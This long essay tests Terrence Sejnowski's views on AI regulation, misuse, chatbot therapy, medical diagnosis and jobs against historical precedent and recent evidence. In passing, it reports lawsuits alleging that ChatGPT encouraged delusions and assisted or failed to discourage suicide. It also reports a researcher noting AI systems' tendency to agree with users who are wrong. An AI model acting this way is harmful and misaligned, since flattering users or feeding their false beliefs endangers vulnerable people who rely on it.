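Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how quickly the techniques then spread. By 1973 researchers could cut DNA with an enzyme that left "sticky" ends, so pieces from different sources joined easily. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. According to Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, everyone complied, and the moratorium was partly meant to allow time for a conference to assess the risks.

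About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar the following February, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, argued for "biological containment", or working with organisms weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a lawyer explained how the scientists might be liable for accidents, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. In the morning Brenner's summary received overwhelming support: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the full statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the moratorium.

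The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They set levels of physical and biological containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and protective clothing. At the middle level of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. As experience showed that the dangers were small, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated.

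### How far Asilomar helps Sejnowski

Asilomar is Sejnowski's best precedent for rules written by the people building a technology. It is also a precedent for a moratorium, which lasted seven months, about as long as the AI pause he rejected. He could fairly reply that the moratorium covered only two types of experiment in a small field, and that everyone observed it. But the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also narrow, since it applied only to training models beyond GPT-4. The greater difference is that AI developers might not have complied.

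Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports that Berg later noted that most of the biologists worked in public institutions, which made it easier to meet and speak openly, while most AI scientists work for private companies. The NIH funded the vast majority of the biologists' projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives this as one reason self-regulation worked, even though no bill on the subject became law. No public body has similar power over the leading AI companies.

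Asilomar is also weaker evidence about safety than its reputation suggests, because the feared hazards turned out not to exist. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1995 that those who had seen no risk were right. The scientists showed that they could stop, agree on precautions and relax them as they learned more, but we don't know how well their rules would have contained something dangerous.

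Some critics object to the whole model. The scientists invited one another, limited the agenda largely to laboratory safety, and never formally discussed an open letter from fellow scientists asking for public participation. Many also hoped that setting strict rules themselves would keep Congress from imposing worse ones. In 2000 some of the original organisers met again, with ethicists, lawyers and officials, and according to Blue and Hogan they judged the model out of date, partly because commercial interests had by then given scientists conflicts of interest. Those conflicts are at least as strong in AI.

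A treaty would not automatically do better. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, an agreement between states, came into effect a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which was easier because the treaty had no inspection system. If Sejnowski wants AI treaties, they will need a way for countries to check on each other.

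### Hinton's record on regulation

Hinton once shared Sejnowski's main objection to a pause. He did not sign the March 2023 letter, and in May of that year he told NPR that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't.

He has since supported stronger laws than any Sejnowski has proposed. In August 2024 he signed a letter in favour of SB 1047, a California bill aimed at developers who spent more than $100 million training a model. The bill would have required them to write safety plans and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, a month before Sejnowski's book came out.

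Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Hinton joined a call in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would stay in place until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. Sejnowski's point about the next six months does not apply to this ban, which has conditions for lifting it instead of a time limit, but the objection about other countries still does. A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that a regulator could use, and Sejnowski has said that AI is already superintelligent in some ways.

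### Builders and governments in late 2026

AI developers have begun to propose their own limits. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). The proposal is close to what Sejnowski admired in Asilomar, but it includes the possibility of stopping.

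The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The labs are still discussing what to measure, and a voluntary agreement would bind only the labs that joined.

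Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

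Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, the kind of delay Sejnowski complained about. If the time horizons METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow to 32 times their present length in that time.

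## Misinformation, misuse and jobs: his claims against the observed effects

Sejnowski has made claims about work and about harms that are already visible, and there is a good deal of evidence about both. Nobody can yet check his views on superintelligence against events.

Sejnowski has never ranked misuse against loss of control. He raised a concern about unintended consequences on Bloomberg, but this is weak evidence that he worries more about misuse, because people who misuse AI usually intend the harm.

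### Fake news and biased data

Sejnowski's favourite example of an unintended consequence is the internet. On CXOTalk he recalled that Google's founders were idealists who expected to democratise information. The results included fake news and echo chambers, which he said "even the experts didn't predict".

Some experts did foresee the harm. In 1996 the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned that the internet might produce "cyberbalkans", in which people deal only with those who share their interests and views. If there is often someone who sees the harm coming, looking for it in advance is more useful than Sejnowski suggests.

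When the host of CXOTalk asked about people who manipulate data to mislead others, Sejnowski called it a very difficult problem and compared detection to an arms race. He hopes developers will add a fact-checking layer to language models and find better ways to trace where information came from. He also wants more people to learn critical thinking. Buntz reports that Hinton, who shares the concern, proposed in August 2024 "inoculating" voters with fake videos that end with a notice that they are fake.

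In October 2026, OpenAI described two influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods of deception. OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, so we can infer little about the total from these two.

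Sejnowski is more hopeful about bias. He said that face recognition worked better on white faces because the training data contained far fewer Black ones, and that developers can correct this by choosing their data more carefully. The evidence mostly supports him. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph and found that they were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In a second test, published in 2019, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies were able to reduce the errors, but they did so after outsiders had measured and published them.

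### Cyberattacks and weapons

In *Why data is the new oil*, adapted from an earlier book, Sejnowski (2018) called machine learning "a relatively modest threat" compared with nuclear weapons and killer organisms. He also predicted that high school students would soon be able to build AI applications, which would mean that criminals could build them too.

Hinton told the audience at his August 2024 talk that releasing the weights of large models was "crazy", because criminals who could never afford to train such a model can adapt one someone else paid for. Two years later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said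 the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but were not new types of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's count doesn't separate those from the rest.

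In the Built In excerpt, Sejnowski describes fighter pilots flying with autonomous drones that scout ahead, jam enemy signals and launch airstrikes. He doesn't say whether a drone should ever choose its own targets. Hinton has called for a worldwide ban on AI-powered military robots. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that they left open whether the rules would be binding.

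### People who confide in chatbots

Sejnowski told Bloomberg and CXOTalk about a study, which he did not name, that found most people preferred an AI therapist to a human one. He was surprised, and thinks people preferred the AI because it is easier to say embarrassing things to a machine that won't judge them. He presented this mainly as a benefit, although on CXOTalk he immediately warned that some unintended consequences would be bad. In the Salk Institute podcast, he praised the film *Her* as a remarkably accurate picture of what is now happening. In the film, a lonely man forms a relationship with his digital assistant, which eventually leaves him.

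A study of preferences can't show whether a chatbot helps people, because they may prefer one that does them no good. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers assigned 210 adults to either a chatbot built for therapy or a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and they didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

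Most people who confide in AI use general-purpose chatbots, without that supervision. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

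These are allegations, and even if all of them are true, they don't show how often chatbots do harm. But Sejnowski's own mirror hypothesis suggests how this harm could happen. A chatbot that tells its users what they want to hear is pleasant company, but a good therapist sometimes has to tell a patient that a belief is false.

### What he expects for jobs

Sejnowski has given much the same answer about jobs since at least 2023. In UC San Diego Magazine's *The Future of AI is Now* (2023), he said that AI would change people's jobs, not take them away, and would make them more interesting. "I'm pretty sure about that," he added. Earlier in the article, he advised readers not to believe anybody's predictions about the future.

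On CXOTalk he limited the promise to "the short run". On Bloomberg he dropped that limit and said young people would have "no trouble whatsoever" finding jobs in the new industry. He expects people who already have jobs to need new skills, and recommends free online courses, one of which he teaches. He estimates that learning to use AI tools well takes perhaps 100 hours.

Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that he had predicted in 2017 that people would keep their jobs. But in a passage adapted from his 2018 book, he wrote that self-driving cars would "soon disrupt the livelihoods of millions of truck and taxi drivers". He also described the German retailer Otto, which used deep learning to predict customers' orders and made its workers more productive without replacing them.

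### The skin-cancer study

His main evidence that AI will help workers keep their jobs is a medical study. In his account on CXOTalk, researchers writing in *Nature* compared an AI with a panel of experts on about 2,000 skin lesions. The AI and the panel were each right about 90% of the time, but doctors who used the AI were right 98% of the time. On the Salk Institute podcast, he gave 92% instead of 90%. He attributes the improvement to the AI having seen more rare conditions and the doctor knowing the common ones better.

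The *Nature* study is almost certainly *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017). They trained a network on about 129,000 images covering 2,032 diseases and compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on images of lesions diagnosed by biopsy. The network did better than most of the dermatologists, but the researchers did not test how dermatologists performed when using it.

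The 98% probably comes from a study of a different cancer. In *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On 130 test slides, the network scored 0.925, a pathologist scored 0.966, and the two combined scored 0.995. Sejnowski may have merged the two studies in his memory. Even in this study, the pathologist read the slides without the AI, and the researchers combined the predictions afterwards.

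None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers, either. They are values of a measure called the AUC, or area under the curve. A network of this kind gives each image a score for how likely it is to show cancer, and somebody has to choose the score above which a patient needs a biopsy or treatment. A low threshold catches more of the cancers (higher sensitivity) but clears fewer of the healthy patients (lower specificity). The AUC sums up performance over every possible threshold, and, leaving ties aside, it has a simple meaning:

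AUC = P(a random image with cancer scores higher than a random image without it)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The error rate that Wang and colleagues report, which fell from 3.4% to 0.52%, is 1 minus the AUC. It measures the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, not the share of patients misdiagnosed, and the two can differ widely. Esteva and colleagues' network sorted lesions into three broad classes correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 66% for two dermatologists.

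Sejnowski's reasoning about different knowledge is still sound. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong about 8% of lesions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of lesions. But they will disagree about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 14.7%, and the doctor has to decide which is right. To reduce the total error to the 2% Sejnowski describes, the doctor would have to settle about 91% of those disagreements correctly.

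### Do people do better with AI?

Later studies did test doctors working with AI. Conger (2024) reports in *AI improves accuracy of skin cancer diagnoses in Stanford Medicine-led study* that AI helped doctors, nurse practitioners and medical students diagnose skin cancer, and that even dermatologists benefited. The underlying paper, by Krakowski and colleagues, pooled earlier experiments. With AI, clinicians caught about 81% of cancers instead of 75%, and correctly cleared 86% of harmless lesions instead of 81.5%. These gains are worthwhile but much smaller than the one Sejnowski describes.

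People using AI don't always do better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone did considerably better than either group. On the podcast The Future of Medicine, Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, attributed such results to human bias, over-reliance on machines, and AI systems' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

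Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a general pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. Compared with people working alone, people with AI did much better (g = 0.64). But compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, the combination did slightly worse (g = −0.23). It gained when the person had been the better of the two and lost when the AI had been.

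This is awkward for Sejnowski because, as AI improves, it will outperform its human partners at more and more tasks. But most of the experiments were short, and hardly any divided the job between people and AI, as a sensible employer might.

Working well with AI doesn't guarantee anyone's job, either. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. Hospitals will need fewer hours of radiologists' time if they screen the same number of women, but may not if better and cheaper screening leads them to screen many more.

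### Fewer openings for the young

Sejnowski was most confident about young people, but the evidence about them so far is against him. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak.

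Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which removes any shock that affects everyone there equally, and the pattern remained when they left out technology firms. But a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring junior office staff first, and this comparison would not remove that effect.

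Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 firms. After firms began recruiting people to integrate generative AI, their junior employment fell relative to that of other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. The decline came mostly from slower hiring rather than layoffs. Sejnowski forecast nearly the reverse, that people already in work would have to adapt while young people would easily get new jobs.

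The effect is hard to see in the economy as a whole. Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release, although a measure of the whole workforce could easily miss a change confined to young people in a few occupations. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, used a large government survey and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Young people's rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was only just statistically significant. Some of those not hired may have found other work or gone back to college.

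Hinton expects much worse. In 2024 he told his audience that there would be "massive job losses", and compared AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which became stronger than people. In 2016 he had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. But radiologists are still in demand, and he later admitted that he had spoken too broadly. Some technology executives have also moderated their predictions. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Sam Altman was "delighted" to be wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Dario Amodei now expects AI to replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones.

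That is close to Sejnowski's view, but a job that changes can still disappear later. Buntz retells the BBC's story of a man who led a team of more than 60 writers and editors at a technology company. The company first used AI to outline articles, then to write them. It laid off most of the team, kept him on to make the AI's prose sound less awkward, and eventually let him go too.
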